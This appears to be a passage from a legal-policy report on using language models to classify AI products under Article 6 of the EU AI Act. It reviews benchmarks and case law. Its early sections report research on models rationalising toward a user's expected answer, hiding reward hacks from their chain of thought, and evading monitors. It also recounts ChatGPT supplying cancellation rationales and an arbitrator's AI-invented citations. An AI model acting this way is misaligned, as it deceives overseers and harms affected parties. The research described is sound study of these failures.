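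In another example, the user asked for five times the cosine of a large number, rounded down, and mentioned having got 4 by hand. Haiku could not calculate the cosine. The researchers found that it had worked backwards from the user's 4, writing an intermediate value of 0.8 so that multiplying by five would give 4. If a prompt indicates that the user expects the label "not high-risk", a model could work backwards in the same way, choosing a description of the product that fits the Article 6(3) exemption.

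Tracing a model's internal computation comes closest to direct evidence of why it gave an answer, but the method is far from routine use. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, most of which were short, whereas a product file can run to hundreds of pages. The method also requires the model's weights, the numbers that define it. A market surveillance authority will not have these for most commercial models unless the developer cooperates.

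### When someone penalises the wrong words

Training can also make a model's written reasoning less faithful. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty meant for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut, also called a reward hack, is a way to score well on a task without doing it properly, such as writing code that passes the tests but does not work. The penalty therefore discouraged the model from writing about shortcuts.

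*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, hacking-related words in the model's reasoning became 61% less frequent, while features of its solutions that usually indicate a hack became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If those features track the real number of hacks, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

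The run was small and produced no released model. However, in a comparable Google run where the reasoning was no longer an input to the penalty, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty likely caused the drop.

Anthropic has made the same mistake as Google. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic exposed the chain of thought of Claude Mythos Preview to its training signal in around 8% of training episodes, and that this was at least the second such incident. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists other ways the written reasoning can stop being informative. One can occur without any accident, because the same model writes the reasoning and the graded answer, so rewarding the style of the answer can change the reasoning too.

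Legal review creates similar pressure. An authority's lawyers will rightly reject a draft that says "the provider is a foreign firm with an unfamiliar name". But if the official regenerates the draft until that sentence disappears, or the vendor trains the next version on drafts that lawyers approved, the name may still affect the label without appearing in the text. The Google result applies directly only to the vendor's training, because regenerating a draft does not change the model. In both cases, though, someone has corrected the wording and assumed that this also improved the decision. It is safer to discard the label along with the draft and find out how many other files the name affected.

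### Whether written reasoning will stay informative

Much of the recent research concerns monitorability, or how well an observer can identify something about a model's behaviour, such as whether it will cause harm. This is a weaker property than faithfulness, because reasoning that never mentions a shortcut may still contain enough clues for a monitor, usually another model, to detect the shortcut.

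OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, examines two indirect signs of how monitorable a model will be. One is how well it can solve problems without writing any reasoning. The other is controllability, meaning how well it can change what its reasoning shows when told to. Models do better without written reasoning when their initial training leaves them with lower perplexity, meaning they predict ordinary text better. Some changes to a model's architecture also improve this ability. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs, and training on text written by other models can both increase controllability. Wang and colleagues call both signs imperfect, but conclude that written reasoning will become harder to monitor as models improve.

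The finding on perplexity is more troubling because every developer tries to lower perplexity. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence from several sources that models which predict text better reliably do more without writing their reasoning down. This effect may already be visible in released models. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's documentation for its Astra model, which reports that the model's chain of thought contains less incriminating information about misbehaviour than that of earlier models. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening.

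The evidence on controllability is more mixed. In March 2026 OpenAI found that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their written reasoning, and that control declined quickly with longer thinking and with more training after the initial stage. The company called this good news, but the November finding about reinforcement learning makes it less reassuring, since reinforcement learning is a large part of that later training. Cheng adds that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had very strong control over its reasoning, but nobody knew when it came out because the benchmark did not exist yet.

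A model's ability to control what appears in its reasoning matters to a regulator who asks for a firm's logs. If the firm told its model to leave out the ranking feature, a model with good control might never mention it in the logs, while one with poor control would probably still mention it somewhere in a long chain of thought.

### The case for optimism

There is most reason to trust a model's written reasoning when the model could not do the task without it. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) distinguished reasoning that rationalises an answer from reasoning that the model needs to compute one. They repeated earlier experiments but made the bad behaviour difficult enough that the model had to work through it in writing. The models' written reasoning then revealed what they were doing. The models could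 learn to obscure it, but only with a lot of help, such as detailed strategies written by people.

The Chen experiment used cues that a model could follow with almost no thought, and so without writing anything about them. On this view, the experiment's low percentages are weak evidence of how much a model would leave out if it had to solve a complicated problem step by step.

*Monitoring Monitorability* supports a moderate version of this optimism. It finds that monitors that can read the chain of thought do better than those that see only a model's actions, and that leading models are generally but not perfectly monitorable. It scores a monitor by multiplying the share of bad cases it catches by the share of good cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero. Longer chains of thought were typically more monitorable. This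 is compatible with Chen and colleagues' finding that unfaithful answers were longer, because a text can omit the decisive cue and still give a monitor more information.

Training can also make a model's written reasoning more informative about its answer. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) rewarded models for reasoning that carries information about their final output. Earlier training had made the reasoning of three models less informative, and monitorability improved in all three. In models without this damage, the written reasoning became more relevant to the answer.

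In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues (2025) describe the readable chain of thought as a real but fragile opportunity to monitor models, and ask developers to consider how their choices affect it. That still seems fair, though the 2026 results suggest the opportunity is shrinking.

### From exam questions to Article 6

None of these experiments asked a model to classify an AI system under the AI Act, so how far their results apply here is a matter of judgement. The results on planted cues probably transfer best, because users do tell models which answer they hope for, and a firm's name or the order of its documents clearly should not affect the label. An authority can test whether changing such factors changes the label without first settling what the law means.

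Results are harder to interpret when the tester varies a legally relevant fact. If changing "flag" to "advisory flag" changes the label, the model may have reacted to the word alone or may have applied the exemption correctly. The clinical trials had clearer criteria, such as the stage of a cancer, whereas Article 6 relies on phrases like "narrow procedural task". A test can establish that the model's answer depended on a fact, but not that the fact should have affected the answer.

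Most of the experiments also examined the chain of thought, while the text that reaches a file is usually a rationale the model writes afterwards. That rationale is unlikely to restore a true cause that the chain of thought omits, and it may drop one that the chain of thought includes. An authority that relies on research about monitorability should therefore keep the chain of thought along with the final text, where the supplier makes it available.

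The optimistic results apply when a model needs written reasoning to classify a system. An authority can test this by asking the model for labels with and without reasoning and comparing them. If a program openly ranks applicants, a current model can probably classify it correctly without writing out its reasoning. The model is more likely to need written reasoning for a product with several modules whose joint output influences an admission decision only through a spreadsheet in the last annex. As models get better at reasoning without writing, fewer files will require written reasoning.

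Even then, the written reasoning gives only limited assurance. The model may need to write out its reasoning to connect the modules, but a foreign-sounding name can bias its assessment slightly towards suspicion without any written reasoning. Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that unfaithful rationalisation remains an important failure in audits for bias. The influences that a reviewing court would most want to know about are often the simplest, which written reasoning is least reliable at revealing.

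### Unfaithful rationales as evidence

Nguyen and colleagues argue that an unfaithful rationale can still be useful to an auditor. They treat the model as a "proxy actor" whose rationale stands in for the account a person would give, but they do not suggest that the model is morally responsible. The rationale shows which considerations the model presents as good reasons, and an auditor can trace a change in those considerations back to the model's training data.

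The researchers tested this on 100 moral dilemmas. In half, a model working as a personal assistant discovers a secret that its user is keeping from a partner. In the rest, a model administering an institution finds that favouritism decided an appointment. The models trained on norm-breaking rules justified concealment as a way to protect the user or avoid consequences, and the researchers could connect this language to the training text. But the models also used responsible-sounding phrases, such as "setting boundaries", to justify withholding information, and an auditor who searched only for suspicious words would have missed them.

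Rationales are useful in classification because there are many to compare. If a model writes that a flag is "merely advisory" for one admissions program and that an identical flag "materially influences" decisions for another, the authority has applied two standards, regardless of how the model reached its answers. An auditor can also use a stated reason to choose which feature to remove when re-running the model.

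Leonelli (2026) argues in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* that explanations constructed after the fact cannot support a genuine challenge in settings such as public benefits. They have no formal relationship to the process that produced the result, so someone who disputes the explanation is disputing an approximation of that process. He thinks explanations that vary arbitrarily between similar cases are worse than none, because they give a false impression of transparency.

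He mainly criticizes techniques in which a separate procedure estimates which inputs mattered to a model, so his argument applies less well to a rationale that the model wrote itself. The argument also understates what a challenger can do in court, where a false statement about the product can defeat an order whether or not it influenced the model. Leonelli's point about unequal treatment is stronger. An auditor who compares thousands of correct paragraphs about profiling will not find such treatment unless they also compare which firms received them.

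## How accurately and consistently models classify AI systems

A model can explain its reasoning faithfully and still choose the wrong label, so an authority that wants to use one also needs to know how often its labels are right. Researchers test this by giving the model descriptions of products and comparing its labels with an answer key. No court has interpreted Article 6 yet, so the key can't be based on rulings, and the results depend heavily on who writes it.

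### Precision, recall and F1

For the label "high-risk", a test produces true positives (TP, high-risk systems that the model flags), false positives (FP, other systems that it flags by mistake) and false negatives (FN, high-risk systems that it misses). Three standard scores combine these counts:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

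Precision is the share of flagged systems that are high-risk. Recall is the share of high-risk systems that the model flags. A model that flags everything has perfect recall but poor precision. The F1 score combines the two and is high only if both are high.

F1 gives both kinds of error equal weight, but they have different legal consequences. If an authority's model wrongly flags the admissions program as high-risk, the firm has a right to be heard and good reason to object. If the program is high-risk and the model misses it, the firm has no reason to object, and the applicants may never find out. Recall is therefore worth examining separately.

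### A test written by a language model

In *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark*, Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues (2026) built a set of 339 short scenarios: 70 prohibited, 86 high-risk, 84 limited-risk and 99 minimal-risk. They turned the Act's rules into flowcharts and wrote a prompt for each category, which OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b used to generate the scenarios. The label treated as correct for each scenario is the category requested in its prompt.

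They then tested a retrieval system built on Mistral Small 3.2, a small 2025 model closely related to the one RTR's chatbot uses.

| Label | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| High-risk | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Limited risk | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| Minimal risk | 0.29 | 0.97 | 0.45 |

The scores for the two upper categories look good, but many scenarios are easy to classify. One describes a "hidden-audio influence platform" that nudges shoppers without their awareness, and no provider would describe its own product that way. Davvetas and colleagues checked samples themselves and found some that could be classified as either prohibited or high-risk. They call the trial a showcase for the dataset and say legal experts still need to validate their work.

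The poor result for minimal risk matters less than it seems, because the model mostly confused it with limited risk. *Rebuilding the pyramid* (Gasiola, 2025) argues that limited risk is not a separate level in the Act. Its transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot, apply alongside the risk levels, so a high-risk system can have them too. Gasiola also thinks the Act implies a level that the usual pyramid leaves out, for systems in a listed use that qualify for the Article 6(3) exemption. The test has no label for these systems, so its scores are of little use in judging how well the model handles the exemption, which is the part of Article 6 that providers will argue over most.

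The test also provides no evidence about models' reasons, because the query included a request for a detailed rationale but the instructions after it limited the answer to a single word.

### What those scores would mean for 1,000 products

Precision depends on how common high-risk systems are, so the 0.82 cannot be applied directly to an authority's caseload. A better starting point is the false-alarm rate, the share of systems that are not high-risk but that the model wrongly flags. Davvetas and colleagues do not report this rate, but it can be calculated from their figures. Weighting by the sizes of the four categories reproduces their averages to within rounding, which confirms that they used all 339 scenarios.

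With a recall of 0.88, the model found about 76 of the 86 high-risk scenarios. With a precision of 0.82, it must have flagged about 17 others as well. There were 253 others, so:

$$\text{false-alarm rate} = \frac{86 \times 0.88 \times \left(\frac{1}{0.82}-1\right)}{339-86} \approx \frac{16.6}{253} \approx 6.6\%$$

Now suppose an authority runs the same model on 1,000 products, of which 100 are high-risk.

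| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 88 | 12 | 100 |
| Not high-risk | 59 | 841 | 900 |
| Total | 147 | 853 | 1,000 |

The model is no worse than before, but its precision falls to 88 out of 147, or about 0.60, because high-risk systems made up a quarter of the test and make up only a tenth of the caseload. An official who had read only the published score would expect about one flag in five to be wrong, but two in five would be. The model's "not high-risk" labels would be right 98.6% of the time, yet 12 of the 100 high-risk systems would escape supervision.

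The assumed share of one in ten is the midpoint of the European Commission's 2021 estimate that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. The false-alarm rate could also change with the mix of cases. Of the 253 other scenarios in the test, 70 were prohibited practices, which are easier to mistake for high-risk systems than a spam filter is, so the rate could be lower in a caseload with fewer of them. But real product files are messier than one-line scenarios, which could raise it.

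### People and models classifying real products

Before the Act became law, the German initiative appliedAI tried to classify AI systems by hand under the drafts of 2021 and 2022. Its *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023) covers 106 systems used in functions such as marketing, accounting and human resources. appliedAI rated 19 as high-risk, 44 as low-risk and one as possibly prohibited, but could not classify the other 42 (40%). In accounting and finance, seven out of ten were unclear.

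Much of the doubt came from the wording of the law. For example, it was unclear whether software that recommends work to an employee "allocates tasks", and whether a tool that predicts when a machine will fail is a safety component of that machine. The collection had grown to 641 systems in appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database* (2024). The database's page warns that the 2023 analysis did not consider the Article 6(3) exemption, which makes the collection less suitable as an answer key for testing models.

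appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* (2026) comes closest to testing models against lawyers on real products. The institute used GPT-4o to collect product descriptions from the websites of 628 German AI startups. Five models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek Reasoner, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and Mistral Large) then labelled each product by majority vote. Two human reviewers checked each label and overwrote those they thought were wrong, which the institute describes as a review by legal experts. The institute counted each startup once, by its riskiest product.

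The models' labels matched the final labels for 501 of 559 startups, or 89.6%. By vote, the models identified all 142 high-risk startups and wrongly flagged 55 others. That gives a recall of 1.00, a precision of 0.72 and a false-alarm rate of 13%, twice the rate calculated from the scenarios.

Perfect recall is suspicious here because the reviewers saw the models' label before forming their own view, and a reviewer who reads a confident "low-risk" with seven steps of reasoning may well accept it. The institute also left out 69 startups that the reviewers could not classify, which were presumably the hardest ones. It did not consider the Article 6(3) exemption either, so some of the 142 may not be high-risk. The study is more useful on how common high-risk systems are. Its figure of 25% is well above the Commission's estimate, though startups are not typical of all AI providers.

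The institute concluded that reliable classification needs both lawyers and technical specialists. Hauer, Krafft and colleagues (2023) had reached the same view in *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act*, when classifying systems under an early draft of the Act. Only the computer scientists on their team recognised some high-risk cases, and only the lawyer recognised others. *Self-Service or Not?* (2026) found in experiments with practitioners that interpreting the Act's terms requires legal expertise, and that overlapping laws, such as the EU's rules on machinery, make classification harder.

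### How far experts agree with each other

A model cannot score well against an answer key that experts dispute. *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool called TERE4AI on two real open-source products. Within the tool, GPT-6 Astra reads a product's documentation and proposes facts, each supported by a quotation, and a fixed script derives the risk level from those facts. The tool labelled both products high-risk.

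One product ranks CVs for recruiters, and all five experts agreed that it was high-risk. The other outlines organs in medical scans and also predicts facts about the patient's body. The tool treated this as biometric categorisation, one of the listed uses. Three experts called the product high-risk, one called it prohibited and one could not tell. Two experts commented that the documentation alone did not support the tool's reasoning. Yet a majority had accepted each fact the tool proposed, so the experts probably disagreed more about what the facts meant in law than about the facts themselves.

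Those experts specialise in AI ethics, not law, and they saw the tool's label before giving their own. Two products are also far too few to calculate an accuracy rate. But the researchers chose the scanning product because its classification was debatable, and it shows how widely answers can vary even when most of the experts accept each fact.

*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) has better figures on disagreement, although it tests compliance rather than classification. GPT-4.1 mini wrote 120 excerpts from the technical files of fictional products, all of them high-risk by design. The question was whether each excerpt complied with one of the Act's requirements, such as human oversight. This is similar to classification in that both tasks apply vague legal terms to a provider's own account of its product.

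Six people with legal training, from students to qualified lawyers, marked the excerpts, with three scoring each one from 1 (very probably not compliant) to 5 (very probably compliant). Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.651, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. For one credit-scoring file, the scores were 1, 5 and 5. Two markers, one habitually strict and one habitually generous, caused much of the disagreement, and without them alpha rises to 0.786.

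Marino and colleagues then compared ten models with the median expert using Cohen's kappa, a similar measure, weighted here to penalise large differences more than small ones. Scores ranged from 0.624 for OpenAI's o3 mini to 0.863 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was within one point of the median on all but seven excerpts.

The two figures are different statistics, so they don't show that Gemini agreed with the experts better than the experts agreed with each other. Gemini was also compared with the experts' median, which smooths out the quirks of individual experts. A fair comparison would measure each expert against the median of the others in the same way.

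### Lenient models

Some models in that test scored compliance too generously. Marino and colleagues found that o3 mini gave higher scores than the median expert on 54.2% of the excerpts and lower scores on only 1.7%. GPT-4o also tended to score too high. Asking it to be "harsh" and "critical" reduced the bias but made its scores worse on every other measure. Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, was slightly stricter than the median expert.

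*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) found a similar problem when GPT-4o marked answers that other models had written for an exam to join Poland's National Board of Appeal. GPT-4o gave higher marks than the official examiners. The gaps were largest for the use of legal provisions and the flow of the argument, where GPT-4o mostly overlooked weaknesses that the examiners had listed.

GPT-4o overrated fluent text with plausible citations, and a generated case for the exemption will look like that. This is a risk for any authority that plans to have a model check providers' files. Newer models may judge such text better, but an authority would have to test them on flawed files to find out.

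### Specialist assistants and general models

Several companies sell assistants built for questions about the Act. The German company regenold invited about 50 organisations to have theirs tested, and five accepted. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) reports the results on 110 questions that none of the entrants had seen. An expert had written or edited each question and listed the points that a correct answer must contain. GPT-5.4 checked the answers against those points. A human reviewer agreed with all 50 checks in a sample, so models may mark answers more reliably against narrow criteria than when they judge an argument as a whole.

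The three general comparison systems were GPT-5.5 with web search, GPT-5.5 with retrieval from the Act, and an unnamed model with built-in search. Only two of the five specialist systems, Pharos Labs and Ansvar AI, scored higher overall than all three, with and without pushback from the user. The overall score rewards short answers, precise references and speed as well as correctness, and the specialist systems had almost no advantage on correctness alone.

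| Assistant | Fully correct answers | Fully correct after pushback |
|---|---|---|
| Ansvar AI (specialist) | 90.3% | 87.0% |
| GPT-5.5 with retrieval | 89.4% | 89.1% |
| Pharos Labs (specialist) | 89.1% | 86.4% |
| GPT-5.5 with web search | 89.1% | 84.8% |
| Antifragile AI (specialist) | 81.2% | 80.0% |
| Anonymous company (specialist) | 80.6% | 85.2% |
| Unnamed model with search | 70.9% | 76.7% |
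| Anonymous university lab (specialist) | 62.7% | 61.8% |

Each question is worth 0.9 percentage points, so the top four systems were about one question apart before the pushback. Nearly every answer from every system sounded professional, including those from the university lab's system, which got more than a third of the questions at least partly wrong.

In the pushback test, Virgolin and colleagues put the question at the end of a longer conversation. After the assistant answered, a scripted user said the answer seemed wrong and might contain hallucinations (invented content), then asked again. The researchers expected this to lower the assistants' scores. Most lost a few points, but two of the weaker assistants gained about five, apparently because they used the second attempt to correct themselves.

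This is mildly reassuring, but the scripted user never said which answer they wanted, as a provider's employee hoping for an exemption might. Some answers could also have changed from right to wrong and been offset in the totals by others that changed from wrong to right.

Two of the questions that the assistants failed most often were about the exemption. One asked whether a system is high-risk if it structures or deduplicates information for a use listed in Annex III. The key required a clear "no", and GPT-5.4 failed 45 of 48 checks because answers such as "not necessarily" did not count. But "not necessarily" is arguably the better answer, since such a system is always high-risk if it profiles people. The scripted conversation in the pushback test includes that rule. Virgolin and colleagues concede that the key may partly reflect the annotator's preference. One person wrote the key and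 another reviewed it. It covers the law as of 1 May 2026, before the July amendments.

### How old the tested models are

Most of these results come from models that firms have since replaced. The startup study used models from 2024 and early 2025, and the newest model in *AIReg-Bench* is GPT-5, from August 2025. Mistral Small 3.2 was less capable than the leading models even when it came out. GPT-5.5, from spring 2026, is more recent but no longer OpenAI's best. Only the TERE4AI study used models close to the current leaders, and it covered two products.

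The figures for older models are therefore probably lower than current models would score on clear cases. A current model would be unlikely to miss 12 out of 100 plainly described high-risk systems. Better models will help less with cases like the scanning product, because experts disagree about the answer.

### Changes between runs, wordings and versions

A model can be fairly accurate and still give two identical products different labels. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 public tools, including a custom version of ChatGPT for questions about the Act. Given the same prompt, the custom ChatGPT labelled a system prohibited when it ran on GPT-4o and high-risk, the correct answer, when it ran on GPT-5. In another conversation, it called a system prohibited, then switched to high-risk after the user objected.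 These single examples show that the label can change, but not how often.

Ten of the 12 tools do not use AI. Tao and colleagues include the European Commission's checker in this group and describe it as a branching questionnaire. The label these tools give depends heavily on how their questions are worded. TÜV Risk Navigator labels a system prohibited as soon as the user selects "real-time biometric identification". Another tool asks whether the identification is remote, in public places and for law enforcement, which is much closer to the actual ban. A private company could truthfully describe the same product to both tools and get different labels. None of the 12 tools checked whether the user's answers were complete or consistent.

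Little is known about how often a current model changes its label when it reads the same file twice. Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test this. Virgolin and colleagues repeated the marking three times but had the assistants answer only once.

If a model labels the admissions program high-risk in 90% of runs, two officials who each run it once will get different labels 18% of the time ($2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1$). If each instead uses the majority label from five runs, that falls to about 2%. Voting makes the labels more consistent, but if the model usually gets the program wrong, the majority label will be wrong more often than the label from a single run.

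Providers can exploit variation between runs. If a model answers "not high-risk" in 10% of runs, a firm that runs it ten times has a 65% chance ($1 - 0.9^{10}$) of getting that answer at least once, with a rationale supporting it. The firm can then file that result and delete the others.

### Why like cases must be treated alike

Inconsistent labels are a legal problem as well as a technical one. When national authorities apply the AI Act, they must respect equal treatment, a general principle of EU law, and may not treat comparable situations differently without an objective justification. In the United States, a federal appeals court held in *Independent Petroleum Association v. Babbitt* (1996) that an agency must treat similar cases similarly unless it can give a legitimate reason not to. In *Vavilov*, the Supreme Court of Canada said that people can expect outcomes not to depend merely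 on who decides their case.

Suppose an authority labels the admissions program high-risk in March, replaces the language model it uses for classification in April, and exempts a rival's identical program in May. The change of model does not justify the different result, because neither the products nor the law has changed. The authority may change its mind if the new model has revealed a mistake, but it should explain the mistake and review the March decision.

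The admissions firm may still find it hard to win on equal treatment, because under EU case law nobody can claim a benefit on the grounds that someone else received it unlawfully. If both programs rank applicants, the rival's exemption was the error, and the firm's program remains high-risk. Equal treatment helps the firm more where Article 6 leaves real room for judgement, such as whether a flag "materially influences" an officer. A model's label is also most likely to vary in these cases.

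Human officials are also inconsistent, as the scores of 1, 5 and 5 for one file show. But an authority can cheaply measure a model's inconsistency before relying on it, by running a few hundred old files through it several times and repeating the test after each update. Without this test, the authority will struggle to explain any inconsistencies that two firms find when they compare their letters.

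## Whether an official who adopts a model's output has decided

An authority must be able to show that one of its officials made the decision, even if it has measured its model's accuracy. Suppose a model recommends labelling the admissions program high-risk and drafts three pages of grounds. If an official at the market surveillance authority does nothing but sign them, the firm can argue that the authority never exercised its power, even if the label is right.

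### Who has to use a legal power

Under an old rule of public law, someone who has been delegated a power by law may not delegate it to someone else. *Delegatus Non Potest Delegare*, a commentary by the Canadian law firm Torkin Manes named after the rule's Latin form, explains how it works in Canada. Courts presume that an official may not pass on a task that involves real discretion or judgement, but clerical work is exempt. A statute can expressly or implicitly allow the official to delegate the power, but the official must still set standards for whoever uses it.

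The rule has always allowed officials to have help. In *Carltona* (1943), the English Court of Appeal accepted that civil servants may take decisions in a minister's name, because no minister could deal personally with everything a department does. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), an earlier round of the stockyards dispute, the US Supreme Court let subordinates take, sift and analyse evidence. But the official who made the order also had to consider the evidence, because "the one who decides must hear".

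Courts are stricter when the help comes from outside. In *Lavender* (1970), an English planning minister refused permission for a gravel pit because his policy was to refuse whenever the agriculture minister objected. The court quashed the refusal because the policy had in effect given the decision to the other minister. In *U.S. Telecom v. FCC* (2004), a US appeals court held that an agency may take outside advice but may not rubber-stamp others' decisions. In *Meroni* (1958), the leading EU case, the body that ran the European coal and steel market had let private agencies calculate a levy on scrap metal and adopted their figures unchanged. The Court of Justice treated this as a delegation of power, which is lawful only for clearly defined executive tasks.

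No one could transfer a legal power to a language model, because it isn't a person or body, so the complaint in our example would be that the official failed to exercise the power. But if the authority's practice is to issue whatever label the model produces, the model has the same role as the agriculture minister in *Lavender* or the scrap agencies in *Meroni*. If the model only finds passages in the product file and lists the firm's objections, it is doing work that subordinates may do under *Morgan*.

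Copying a draft does not by itself prove that the official failed to decide. In *Cojocaru* (2013), a Canadian judge had copied 321 of the 368 paragraphs in his reasons almost word for word from one side's submissions. The Supreme Court of Canada disapproved of the practice but did not set the judgment aside for that reason. The challenger had to show that a reasonable person would conclude that the judge had not put his mind to the issues. The judge had rejected some of the arguments made by the side he copied from, which was evidence that he had considered them. An official who struck out one of the model's grounds and can explain why would have similar evidence.

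### The humanities grants case

The leading case on a public body that adopted a chatbot's classifications is *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, which a federal court in New York decided on 7 May 2026. The NEH is a US agency that funds scholarship, museums and teaching. By statute, its chairperson awards the grants, usually after hearing from a council of private citizens with expertise in the humanities. In early April 2025 the government ended more than 1,400 NEH grants, worth over $100 million in total.

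In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*, Judge McMahon (2026) reconstructed the events from emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony. Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) first rated grants awarded under President Biden as high, medium, low or "not applicable" for their connection with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and related subjects. Two staff members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, then took over. Neither had experience in government or in awarding grants.

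Fox looked for more grants to cancel among those that NEH staff had marked "not applicable". He pasted each project's short description into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to begin its answer with "Yes" or "No" and use fewer than 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI, and he testified that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood it. He and Cavanaugh did not read the grant applications.

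The prompt had two faults besides the missing definition. Almost anything relates "at all" to diversity or inclusion, so "yes" was an easy answer. The prompt also put the label before the explanation, so the explanation could not have influenced the label.

ChatGPT answered "yes" for a history of plastics in city building codes, an edition of ancient Roman laws and a plan to digitise old Boston Pops concerts. It also answered "yes" for discussions of Chinese American veterans' experiences, but "no" for a reading programme for veterans and others in West Texas. McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants and supplied them. This is possible but untested, and the wording of the question alone may explain the results.

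Fox copied the answers into the lists of grants to cancel, under the heading "DEI Rationale". NEH's acting chair, Michael McDonald, did not know the answers came from ChatGPT. On 1 April he told Fox by email that there was no justification for cancelling a project if the rationale made clear that the project had no DEI component. He added, "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. Fox then sent the termination letters from an email account outside NEH, with McDonald's name typed at the bottom.

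Those letters did not give recipients the generated rationales. The version the opinion reproduces is a template that cites the President's agenda, the agency's priorities and a failure to comply with the grant's terms, but does not mention DEI.

McMahon ruled for the plaintiffs on three grounds:

- **The First Amendment.** The government ended grants because of the viewpoints it saw in them, and because it associated them with the Biden administration.
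- **The equal protection component of the Fifth Amendment.** It used race, ethnicity, national origin, religion, sex and sexual orientation as criteria for choosing grants to cancel.
- **Lack of statutory authority.** DOGE staff chose the grants, and Congress had given DOGE no power over them.

McMahon did not decide the claims under the Administrative Procedure Act, partly because recent Supreme Court orders had put her jurisdiction over them in doubt. She therefore did not rule on arbitrary-and-capricious review or on whether generated reasons can be adequate. All three grounds would have applied equally if Fox had written every rationale himself.

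The opinion does establish, at least for that court, that when the government adopts generated classifications in its official actions, they are its own for constitutional purposes. The government had argued that any classification by viewpoint was ChatGPT's doing. McMahon replied, "There is no distinction to be drawn here between the Government and ChatGPT." Fox had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. The government could not name a case in which he had reviewed a rationale, disagreed with it and kept the grant.

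So the government was responsible for labels that nobody had properly reviewed, but McDonald's signature did not make the terminations his decision. McMahon called McDonald's name on the letters a "fig leaf". Both findings can stand because a public body can be liable for an act that the wrong person carried out. In our example, an official who signs a generated order without reading it could make the authority responsible for every error in the text and still leave it without a valid decision.

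Fox and Cavanaugh had displaced McDonald, who had authority over the grants, so McMahon did not have to rule on whether McDonald would have made the decision if he had put the question to ChatGPT himself and signed the results unread. That would have been much closer to the case of the market surveillance official.

Her approach to responsibility would help the admissions firm only if the firm could prove what the model had done. In the humanities case, the protected characteristics appeared in the rationales, and Fox defended some of those rationales under oath. He agreed, for example, that a film about a massacre of Black Americans counted as DEI because it focused on "a singular race". If a model labels the program high-risk because of the firm's foreign-sounding name but writes only about profiling, the order contains no such evidence.

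McMahon declared the terminations unlawful and permanently barred the government from enforcing them, but did not order it to pay out the money. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities* records that the government appealed on 6 July 2026 and, as of late August, lists no decision on the appeal. The plaintiffs have a separate appeal in the same court over closed NEH offices and cancelled programmes (ACLS 2026).

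### The arbitrator in Quebec

In *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec* (2026), the arbitrator with the power to decide the case used the model himself. He dismissed a claim for about C$1.2 million over residential placements in Quebec's health system because the claimants had started too late. Their lawyers then looked up his sources and found that the scholarly articles and four court decisions he cited did not exist.

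Quebec's Superior Court quashed the award, although the province's law makes arbitral awards hard to overturn. Administrative Law Matters explains that the invented sources were the only articles and decisions the arbitrator relied on, and were central to his legal analysis. Justice Sheehan inferred that the arbitrator had not done the job himself, although the parties had chosen him to decide their dispute and were entitled to expect that he would.

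Commentators disagree about how much drafting help the ruling allows. Torkin Manes reads it as barring adjudicators from having an algorithm draft the decision at all, and quotes a passage saying the chosen arbitrator should write the decision without delegating to third parties. Administrative Law Matters cites another passage, in which Sheehan accepts that clerks and colleagues may help draft reasons as long as the appointed person actually decides.

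The stricter reading fits private arbitration better than public administration. Sheehan based the passage on the parties' freedom to choose their arbitrator, the role of writing in reaching an informed decision, the secrecy of deliberations and public confidence in arbitration. The admissions firm did not choose the official who handles its file, and authorities routinely have staff draft their orders. But the point about writing, which Pasquale and Malgieri also make, applies to any decision-maker.

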